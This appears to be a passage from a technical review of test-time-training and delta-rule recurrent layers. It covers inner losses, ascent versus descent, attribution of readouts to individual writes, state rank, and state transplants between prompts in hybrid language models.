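Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proves a version that leaves the values unchanged, which is useful if another part of the network also needs them. The proof compares a network that ascends with one that descends and has the opposite sign on the initial last matrix and on whatever reads the layer's output. The gradient for the last matrix does not depend on that matrix, while the gradient for the earlier weights changes sign with it. The last matrices therefore remain negatives of each other, the earlier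 weights stay identical, and both networks compute the same outputs at every token. The proof requires that the last layer have no bias and that any processing of the gradient preserve a change of sign, as exact orthogonalization does.

So we should expect similar performance after retraining, whether or not the layer works as a memory. The proof removes the reason to expect ascent to fail, though it doesn't guarantee that two training runs find matching solutions. Hu also inspected the code for ViTTT and found that its ascent option reverses the gradients of the gated layer only. The convolution still uses gradient descent, so the ViTTT result labeled as ascent tests it only in the gated layer.

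With a squared error, the sign matters. Ascent gives

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ,

and multiplying by k_t shows that the error on the current pair grows by the factor 1 + β_t‖k_t‖², where descent multiplies it by 1 − β_t‖k_t‖². Negating the values does not repair this. It turns the update into

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ + β_t (S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ,

which writes the value with the right sign but then adds to the old response along the key instead of subtracting from it. With keys of length one and a write rate of 0.1, the old response to a key that recurs 100 times grows almost 14,000-fold. Outer training could limit the growth by choosing very small write rates or, if the layer has a forget gate, by shrinking the state.

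Hu tested retraining on a small classifier with eight classes, a squared inner error and a fixed step size of 0.35. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The prompts had only 12 labeled examples, so ascent could make the old content grow at most 37-fold, even if all the keys were identical. A text of several thousand tokens would be a harder test for ascent, and nobody has retrained a large squared-error model this way.

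When Hu reversed the sign in the 760-million-parameter TTT-Linear after training, the model's perplexity rose from 12.77 to 2,595.69. Switching off the updates gave 54.18. This model depends on its inner updates and on their direction, but its slow weights were not retrained after either change.

*Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that slow weights can compensate for much more than a sign. Li, Han and colleagues replaced the softmax attention in a trained image classifier and kept its other weights. When they froze those weights and trained only newly added ones, a two-layer inner network reached 65.98% accuracy, against 72.05% for the original classifier. Plain linear attention, which had no new parameters to train, reached 3.71%, and adding trainable projections for queries and keys raised this to 24.39%. When they trained all the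 weights, plain linear attention reached 63.30% and the two-layer network 68.14%, which reduced the gap between them from about 62 points to about 5. When Liu and colleagues find that a component makes little difference after retraining, this may be partly because the rest of the network has adapted to compensate.

### Queries that look nothing like keys

In linear attention, keys and queries affect the output only through the products k_iᵀq_t. If we multiply all keys by an invertible matrix A and all queries by the inverse of Aᵀ, every product stays the same. For example, a network could make the first coordinate of every key ten times larger and the first coordinate of every query ten times smaller. Keys and queries would then occupy different regions, but the layer would retrieve exactly what it did before. The same change also preserves the scores in softmax attention, so a memory does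 not require queries to occupy the same region as keys.

The delta rule allows less freedom because it also uses keys to read from the state. Its error stays the same only if A is a rotation or reflection, and the queries must then undergo the same transformation as the keys. The position of queries relative to keys would therefore be more informative about retrieval in a DeltaNet. The argument for linear attention does not carry over exactly to LaCT, whose inner network passes keys and queries through the same nonlinear function. But outer training always evaluates that network at the queries, so they are unfamiliar inputs only relative to the keys used in the inner loss.

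Reading with the key is also compatible with the layer acting as a memory. LaCT's language model reads its state before writing the current chunk, so a token that reads with its own key receives what earlier chunks stored under similar keys. Tandon and colleagues made nearly the same change in their key–value model, with no significant effect on its loss. Kong and colleagues share one projection between queries and keys to save parameters, but they report no comparison with separate projections.

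Using one vector as both key and query should hurt some kinds of recall. Completing a repeated "Hakuna Matata" requires the key at the first "Matata" to represent the preceding word and the query at the second "Hakuna" to represent the current one. A shared vector can do both only by mixing the two words, which also produces false matches. Average perplexity would hardly change, because few tokens depend on distant recall and LaCT's window attention handles nearby repetitions. A retrieval test on the retrained models would be more informative.

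### How much the correction contributes

Fitting differs from accumulation because it subtracts what the state already predicts. If the inner loss explains why the layer is useful, removing this subtraction should noticeably hurt performance.

Tang and colleagues compared four inner losses, keeping the rest of the model the same, and measured validation loss after training on 10 billion tokens.

| Inner loss | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
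|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.0380 | 2.7949 |
| Inner product | 3.0383 | 2.7938 |
| Root of the mean squared error | 3.0658 | 2.8041 |
| Absolute error | 3.2665 | 2.9727 |

The squared and absolute errors both reach their minimum when every response equals its value, yet they produce very different models. The squared error and the inner product produce almost equally good models, although the inner product has no minimum. The results therefore follow the form of the write more closely than what fully minimizing the loss would achieve. The gradient of the absolute error keeps only the sign of each error, so large and tiny errors cause writes of the same size.

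Small steps may partly explain the near tie. These models began training with a step size of about 0.001 and computed gradients over chunks of 256 tokens. If the state starts at zero and keys have length one, the response after one chunk is at most about a quarter the size of a value, so there is little to subtract early on. When Tang and colleagues began with a step size near 1 and no decay, the squared error became much worse (3.60), while the inner product reached 3.24. When many gradients are computed at the same state, their combined correction can overshoot.

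Hu removed the correction from trained TTT-Linear models. In these models, a normalization follows the inner prediction, which already weakens the correction. The squared error differs from the inner-product loss by the term ½‖y‖², where y is the normalized prediction. If the normalization scales every coordinate equally and adds no offset, y always has the same length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the term contributes no gradient. TTT-Linear starts its outer training this way. After training, the scales differ between coordinates, and the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction has on average about a quarter of the norm of the full gradient.

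Removing that part raised perplexity on *War and Peace* from 12.77 to 13.15 in the 760-million-parameter model and from 11.34 to 11.68 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Restoring the original size of each write hardly changed these results. Switching off all updates raised perplexity more than fourfold. Without the explicit correction, the models kept most of the benefit of writing to the state, at least on this one book. But the remaining gradient depends on the state through the normalization, so Hu does not treat it as a purely additive write.

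### Better solvers, better models

Results from networks trained with a better solver count against the skeptical view. In an otherwise matched comparison, MesaNet's nearly exact fit gave small gains in perplexity and recall over Gated DeltaNet. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for nonlinear memories, but it starts from a result that fits the skeptical view.

LaCT language models with 500 million parameters were trained in two ways. In the serial version, each chunk's gradient depends on the current state, as usual. In the parallel version, every gradient is computed from the initial state, so no write depends on earlier ones. The parallel version was better on average at finding a hidden item in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

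Li and colleagues suspected that optimization was failing. They took keys and values from a trained attention model and fitted them with either one matrix or a two-layer network. After a single pass over the data, the matrix could have the lower error, and the network's greater capacity helped only after more passes. A layer that processes a text once may therefore never benefit from that capacity.

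DeltaTTT therefore replaces joint training of the two layers with two delta rules. The first matrix, A, learns to predict v_t from k_t. The second, B, learns to predict the same v_t from φ(Ak_t), where φ is a fixed nonlinearity. The retrieval columns give percent accuracy on three versions of the task.

| Memory | Training loss | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
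| LaCT, serial | 1.990 | 44.85 | 28.10 | 11.80 | 28.25 |
| LaCT, parallel | 1.984 | 90.85 | 15.80 | 6.95 | 37.87 |
| DeltaTTT | 1.952 | 91.70 | 51.00 | 8.70 | 50.47 |

The parallel model's higher average comes entirely from version 1, the easiest, and serial updates did better on the other two. The claim that ignoring earlier writes improves retrieval therefore holds only for the simplest kind of retrieval.

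DeltaTTT had lower training loss and higher average retrieval than both. On one 32,000-token text, its updates reduced the error on its own key–value pairs by 82%, compared with 71% for a DeltaNet. When Li and colleagues kept the second matrix fixed during the text, average retrieval fell to 36.02%.

Here a closer fit came with better performance, unlike in the test with extra steps, because outer training had adapted to the better solver. But each model produces its own keys and values, so the 82% and 71% describe fits to different data. DeltaTTT also has a second matrix and a different inner network, which could help for reasons unrelated to fit. MesaNet, which provides cleaner evidence, shows smaller gains.

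Even a perfect fit helps only if the stored pairs are useful for prediction. *In-Place Test-Time Training (2026)* analyzes a simplified text in which one token always follows another, as "Matata" follows "Hakuna". If the layer stores the embedding of the current token as the value, it retrieves "Hakuna" when "Hakuna" appears again. The expected change in the score of the correct next token is then at most proportional to the overlap between the embeddings of different tokens, which the analysis assumes to be small. Storing the next token's embedding instead raises that score. A key–value layer can avoid the problem if earlier layers supply each key with the preceding word, but only outer training rewards this, not the layer's inner loss.

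### Storage without a close fit

The retrieval results also show that the fast weights store something. All the recurrent models that Li and colleagues trained have 24 layers and window attention over 512 tokens. Information can travel through the windows at most about 512 tokens per layer, or about 12,300 tokens in total. In texts of 32,000 tokens, the parallel LaCT found the hidden item 88.8% of the time on the easiest version of the task. If the items are spread evenly over the text, the windows could reach fewer than 40% of them. Information about the other items it found must have passed through the fast weights, even though this model's writes never correct earlier ones.

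This fits the view that the layer is a form of linear attention, because linear attention is itself a memory, with the same recurrence as Kohonen's correlation matrix memory. So the experiments by Liu and colleagues weaken a more specific claim, that a lower inner loss makes the layer more useful. Their abstract presents linear attention as an alternative to memorization, but their experiments are consistent with both.

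A close fit should matter most when a text changes an association, such as when a character moves to a new city. Hu simulated this by writing an old value and then a new one under noisy versions of the same key, in 128 dimensions. The score was the reading's similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. Additive writes scored about zero because they keep both values with equal weight. The delta rule with a step size of 1 scored 0.999 without noise, 0.738 with moderate noise and 0.128 with strong noise.

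Small steps make replacement slow. In the 760-million-parameter TTT-Linear, the typical product of step size and squared key length ranged from 0.0014 to 0.042, depending on the layer. With that product at 0.01, the plain delta rule needs about 79 repetitions of the old value followed by 79 of the new one for the score to reach 0.5. This count does not transfer directly to TTT-Linear because of its normalization, and Hu notes that there is still no direct test with changed facts in a trained model.

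## What can be inspected under each reading

A delta-rule layer computes its state, write errors, write rates and, in gated versions, forget gates as it runs, so anyone with the model's weights can record them directly. The iterates of an optimization over depth are not explicit variables in the program. A researcher can record the residual stream, but still has to find out which direction in it, if any, holds a prediction or an error.

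### Splitting a readout into its writes

In the write-error form, the state is a sum of terms u_i k_iᵀ, one per token, each shrunk by the forget gates since then. Multiplying by the query gives

o_t = Σ_{i≤t} (α_{i+1}⋯α_t) u_i (k_iᵀq_t).

Each term is the product of how much of a write has survived, what the layer wrote, and how well the key matches the query. Without a gate, the first factor is 1. In the two-token example with β = 1, querying with the first key gives 1 from token 1 and −0.6·0.6 = −0.36 from token 2, for a total of 0.64.

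This split is exact for what the query reads from the matrix, but the layers in the Qwen3.5 models then pass that reading through a normalization, an output gate and a projection (*Beyond K/V Caches*, 2026). The gate and the projection preserve sums. The normalization divides the reading by its own size, so the terms add up only if we treat that size as fixed. These layers also keep a short convolution history, a window of recent features that they mix into each new key, value and query, so a token's write also contains information from the tokens just before it.

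Later terms also depend on earlier writes, so a token's term may differ from the effect of removing that token. Token 2 writes −0.6 only because token 1 stored a 1. Without token 1, token 2 would write 0, and the reading at the first key would be 0. Removing token 1 therefore lowers the reading by 0.64, although its term is 1. Removing token 2 raises the reading from 0.64 to 1, as its term of −0.36 predicts, because no later write depends on token 2.

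Expanding the recurrence in the original values gives another exact split. The value of token 1 then contributes

v_1 k_1ᵀ(I − k_2k_2ᵀ)k_1 = 0.64,

and the value of token 2, which is zero, contributes nothing. The split by writes records what each token added to the matrix. The split by values predicts how the reading changes if a value changes while keys, gates and write rates stay fixed. Neither predicts the effect of changing a key, which alters what the layer reads, what it erases and what later queries match.

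The effect of deleting a write can depend on whether the layer recomputes later writes. If we delete the first write and keep the second as recorded, the readout is −0.36. If the layer recomputes the second write, the readout is 0.

*WriteSAE* (2026) studies single writes in Gated DeltaNet with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data as combinations of a few learned patterns. Each pattern is an outer product, like the layer's own writes, and can replace one. Of 316 patterns in use, 222 closely matched the direction of actual writes. To trace the effect of a small added write on later outputs, the method multiplies the write by every later forget gate. This is exact if the later writes stay fixed. If the layer recomputes them, each step multiplies the added matrix by α_t(I − β_t k_tk_tᵀ), which also erases the part along the new key.

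Deleting every occurrence of the 222 patterns raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token on 20 unseen passages, while random writes of matching size raised it by 0.226 bits. The model is therefore sensitive to what the state contains. The small effect of deletion is harder to interpret, because the deleted information may have been unimportant or available elsewhere in the network.

### From one readout to a whole response

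The terms above cover one memory in one layer, while *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a complete response back to the words of the prompt. It computes the log-probability of the same stored response after the original prompt and after a version in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each word under study. It then divides the difference among those words, working backward through every operation in the network.

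Attribution is difficult when several inputs of an operation change at once. Suppose one factor of a product rises from 1 to 3 and the other from 2 to 4, so the product rises by 10. Multiplying each factor's change by the average of the other factor assigns 2·3 = 6 to the first and 2·2 = 4 to the second. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the method similarly averages two exact splits of the whole recurrence and passes shares back through values, keys, queries and both gates. A token's share can therefore include the positive or negative effects of later corrections that its write caused.

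The total is exact, but the shares depend on which factor we assume changes first. If the first factor had changed before the second, its share would have been 4 and the second factor's 6.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention, and compared it with an earlier method, FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, DeltaTrace's top-ranked sentences contained all the supporting facts in 95.8% of examples, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. If a ranking is good, masking the top-ranked words should also make the response less likely early on. By this measure, DeltaTrace did better on 9 of 13 tasks but worse on all three tasks that ask for the values of several keys. These scores are for the whole network, so they do not show how well DeltaTrace handles the recurrent layers alone.

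### Write rates that fall along the sequence

The best measurements of learned write rates come from models that classify table rows. In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026) trained DeltaNets with 12.5 million parameters to predict a row's class from labeled rows in the context. Row order carries no information, so a good learner should give all the labeled rows similar weight.

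Whether a DeltaNet does so depends on β. In the simple case where all keys are the same vector of length one, the weight of row s in the state after n rows is

β_s (1 − β_{s+1})⋯(1 − β_n).

With a constant rate of 0.01, a row 1,000 places back has about 0.00004 of the newest row's weight. With β_t = 1/t, each of the n rows has weight 1/n, so the state is a plain average. The write rate should therefore fall as rows accumulate.

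In the trained models, the rate falls along the sequence, most clearly in the deeper layers. The models have no position signal, so any information about position in these layers must come from what earlier layers have computed. But the rates do not fall far enough, and the models, trained on at most 1,000 rows, lost accuracy at two to four times that number. Models trained on up to 64,000 rows had lower rates late in the sequence and kept more of the early rows.

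Schnurr and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying β_t by 256/(t + 256), which reduces the write rate by half at row 256 and to 0.2% of its original value at row 128,000. Models trained with this factor kept improving beyond 1,000 rows and declined only slightly at very long lengths. This result is much better evidence that the write rates were part of the problem than the falling curves alone, although training could also adapt the keys and values to the new schedule.

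They also froze all slow weights and ran gradient descent directly on the state matrices of every layer, so that the whole network predicted the labels in the context. On five large real datasets, this raised the average ROC-AUC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.861 to 0.890, compared with 0.879 for softmax attention. A matrix of this size can therefore hold the information needed for the task, but the layer's own updates don't produce it.

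The state that best fits each layer's keys to its values is apparently not the one that performs best on the task. Schnurr and colleagues also trained a model that computes this regularized fit exactly. It scored 0.803 on the larger TabArena benchmark, below the 0.810 of DeltaNet with falling write rates. They conclude that the inner loss is an incomplete proxy for task performance.

One of their measurements connects the token and layer axes. In causal linear attention, the direction of the state kept drifting from where it pointed after 1,000 rows, most strongly in deeper layers. With full attention, it settled. The state is a sum of outer products, so the order of its terms doesn't matter, and its direction would also settle under causal attention if the keys and values of successive rows came from one fixed distribution. The drift probably comes from changes in that distribution, because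 under a causal mask earlier layers compute each row's representation from a different amount of context. So even though we can read a deep layer's state exactly, we have to look at the layers below it to explain why it changed.

### The problem that each head solves

A MesaNet head solves a regression, and the difficulty of that regression can be computed from the head's matrix H_t. In almost every layer of trained MesaNets, von Oswald and colleagues found one or two heads for which the condition number of H_t + λI was large and grew along the text. For the other heads, it stayed low and fairly constant. The heads that needed more solver steps often had forget gates close to 1, so they retained nearly all earlier information.

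With keys of length one and write rates up to 1, a forget gate of 0.99 keeps the eigenvalues of H_t below 100, however long the text. With a gate of 1, the largest eigenvalue can grow to the number of tokens. If λ = 1, the condition number is at most 101 with a gate of 0.99 and at most 2,049 after 2,048 tokens with a gate of 1.

The condition number of H_t + λI also indicates where the exact solver could matter. When it is close to 1, the matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity, so solving the system does little more than rescale the query, and the head behaves much like gated linear attention. When it is large, the solver can change the query's direction, but the condition number doesn't measure whether this improves the prediction.

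We can also compute the rank of the state exactly. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, note that it cannot exceed the number of linearly independent keys or write errors. Noisy matrices nearly always have full rank, so the paper uses the effective rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A state with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but an effective rank of only 1.03. A few directions similarly dominated the state of a trained DeltaNet with 370 million parameters.

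Singular values are safer to interpret than single entries of the matrix. A joint rotation of all keys and queries, which leaves a delta-rule layer's output unchanged, alters the entries of the state but not its singular values. (The convolutions in practical models act on each coordinate separately, which does give the coordinates some meaning.)

Dominant directions can make the output sensitive to errors in the query. If the effective rank is 4% of its maximum, then for the worst combination of query and noise, a small relative error in the query produces a relative error at least five times as large in the output.

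A layer whose state has low effective rank may still need much of its memory for recall. Nazari and Rusch removed half of the key coordinates from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters and briefly fine-tuned it. Perplexity on WikiText-2 improved from 16.8 to 16.3, probably because of the fine-tuning. But accuracy on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, fell from 38.8% to 27.5% on texts of 4,000 tokens. Removing the coordinates therefore hurt recall but had little effect on average next-token prediction. One possible reason is that effective rank gives little weight to directions with small singular values, where the layer may store an association that matters for one rare query.

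The same reduction in the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B lowered the RULER score only from 93.9% to 93.6%. Nazari and Rusch suggest that the model's softmax layers provide a separate route to distant tokens.

### Moving a state from one prompt to another

Recording a state shows what a layer holds, and researchers have copied states between prompts in hybrid models to find out what the rest of the network does with them. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The model repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer. When they cut the network off at different depths, retrieval stayed at chance until the part they kept included the fifth softmax layer.

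They then took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. Just before the last token, they copied the states of the three recurrent layers below that softmax layer from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the states of either of two earlier groups of layers never had this effect, and neither did replacing the three layers' inputs at the last token. The states must therefore have held the information about which key to look up.

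When the output of the same three layers was removed, however, the model still answered every question correctly. The attention of the softmax layer above them to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later softmax layers found the entry from a weaker signal. Removal tests whether the network can manage without a component, so a transplant is needed to test whether the component's content can steer the answer. With removal alone, Zeng and colleagues would have missed the mechanism. Transplants can miss things too. In the 27-billion-parameter model, no single group redirected the answer, although several groups together did so in 98% of cases.

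Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, intervened earlier, before the model had read the question. They worked with Qwen3.5-4B and with Falcon-H1-3B, which has Mamba-type recurrent layers. They kept either the recurrent states or the softmax attention cache (the stored keys and values) from a first passage. The models retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items with the attention cache alone, and none with the recurrent states alone. The result was reversed for an instruction to answer in a certain language, where the models retained 70% to 80% of normal performance with the recurrent states and about 1% with the cache.

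A model never has half its memory blanked in training, which could partly explain the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the intact cache from one passage with the intact recurrent states from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the value from the first passage in the language requested by the second.

The two studies exchanged recurrent states at different times, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether those states matter for retrieval. Afendulev and colleagues exchanged the states after the model had processed only the dictionary, and the model then processed the question normally. Zeng and colleagues made the exchange after the question had been processed too. Both results make sense if softmax attention looks up the dictionary entry while the recurrent states carry the request.

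With only its recurrent states, a model also falsely recognized words it had not seen. After a list including "bed", "pillow" and "dream", it identified "sleep" as a word from the list. It also identified "sunlight" after seeing both "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely made such errors when only one part of the compound had occurred. A sum of outer products could produce these errors. If nine stored keys each overlap by 0.3 with the key of an absent word, and all nine carry the same value, linear attention returns 2.7 times that value, more than it would return for a single stored word. Afendulev and colleagues did not measure the keys, so this explanation is a guess.

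### Looking for iterates in the residual stream

Under the layer-wise reading, a stack of layers takes gradient steps on a regression. In the hand-built network, we know which slot holds the error. In a trained network, researchers have to fit a probe at each layer. The 2023 probes became more accurate with depth, which shows that a linear function can recover the probed quantity better from later layers. The layers may have computed it step by step, collected it from more tokens, or only rewritten information that was already there into a form that a linear probe can use.

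Gradient descent can lower the loss without steadily improving every quantity a probe might measure. In the two-token example with full attention, each layer takes an exact gradient step. The first layer lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.18 but changes the error on the second pair from 0 to −0.6. The third layer lowers the loss from 0.065 to 0.023 but leaves the prediction for the query at −0.48. A probe for that error at the first layer, or for that prediction at the third, would show no progress. Averaging over many prompts can hide such cases.

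A stricter test would compare how the error changes along each eigenvector of H. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ per layer. If a single η predicted these factors for many directions and prompts, the result would be hard to explain as general refinement. The test is weaker if each layer can have its own step size and preconditioner, as in the deeper models that researchers have matched to GD++.

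Probes can also test whether a model has gathered the inputs that a method needs. In their 2023 study of next-token prediction, von Oswald and colleagues used a probe to recover token 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50. When they trained models on sequences in which one observation no longer revealed the full state of the system, the probe could also recover tokens 46 to 48. The first layer had apparently learned to gather as many observations as the task required. Gathering these observations makes a later regression possible but isn't evidence that the model performs one.

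The most direct test is to change an error and see whether the prediction changes with it. After two layers in the example, the slots of the two tokens hold 0.36 and 0. If we set the first slot to 0, the remaining layers have no error to correct, and the prediction for the query stays at −0.48 instead of moving toward −0.75. In a trained network, the researcher would shift the representation along the direction found by the probe and check whether the output changes as expected.

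Researchers often replace the entire representation instead. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) does this in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and takes the replacement from another pass, example or position. According to the study, a complete replacement may transfer several properties at once, including the content and how far the computation has progressed.

Replacing a single token's representation with one from an earlier pass is more informative than replacing every position at once. Replacing every position makes the same layers repeat the same computation on the same inputs, which also reveals little about what that computation is. In the example, the first token's slot held 0 after one layer, so restoring that earlier representation after two layers makes the same change described above, and the regression account predicts where the output will stop.

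| Quantity | How a researcher obtains it | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| State (tokens) | Record it | Copy it into another prompt |
| Write error (tokens) | Record it, or compute it from the state, key, value and gates | Delete or replace one write, with later writes fixed or recomputed |
| Write rate and forget gate (tokens) | Record them | Rescale them |
| Prediction or error after each layer (depth) | Fit a probe | Shift the representation along the probed direction |
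| Fitted weights after each layer (depth) | Reconstruct them from the errors and inputs | Change the errors from which they follow |
| Step size and preconditioner (depth) | Fit them to the model's behavior or slow weights | Change the inputs' eigenvalues and compare the errors at each layer |

### The same loss in different jobs

The loss that a Gated DeltaNet layer descends has the same form in every layer. Yet in Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues found two groups of these layers doing different jobs. The group below the softmax layer that retrieves the answer carries the question. The first group in the network passes on which word each token is. For the dictionary task, the researchers could replace this first group with one linear map applied to each token separately, and every answer remained correct. (Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the group normally does more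 than this.)

Layers with different inner losses can also do the same job. The recurrent layers in IBM's Granite 4.0 are Mamba-2 layers, a form of gated linear attention with a correlation loss instead of Gated DeltaNet's squared error. Zeng and colleagues removed the layers that carry the question from a Granite model with 1 billion parameters, and accuracy fell to 1%. They then inserted the corresponding layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, fitting linear maps to translate between the two models' representations and leaving both models' weights unchanged. Accuracy rose to 92%. The opposite exchange raised accuracy from 30% to 95%. The task is small and artificial, but the result shows that we can't infer what a layer does for the network from the form of its inner loss.

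The layer's role depends on the keys, values and queries that result from training and on what later layers do with its output. Neither reading has a variable for how training selects those keys, values and queries. Under the token reading we can record the keys and values, and under the depth reading we may find that they match the inputs and labels of a regression, but in both cases we need the outer loss and the data to explain why training produced them.

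The objective of the whole network, if it has one, is even harder to inspect. LaCT models retrained with inner steps that increase the inner loss instead of reducing it performed about as well as before, so even the direction of those steps need not correspond to anything the network achieves.

Von Oswald and colleagues make a limited connection between MesaNet and mesa-optimization, in which training on one objective produces a system that itself optimizes something. They write that next-token training discovers the objectives that a MesaNet's layers optimize while the model runs, but that the optimizers are part of the architecture. These objectives are regressions from keys to values, a new one for each head at each token. With a complete record of them, we could compute everything that the layers read from memory, but that would not amount to knowing a goal of the model.

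In the language experiment, Afendulev and colleagues carried over only the recurrent states from the instruction to answer in French, and the model greeted the user with "Bonjour!" The inner loss of those layers measures how closely S k matches v and has no term for French. The researchers exchanged the states and read the answers to learn that the states carried the instruction.
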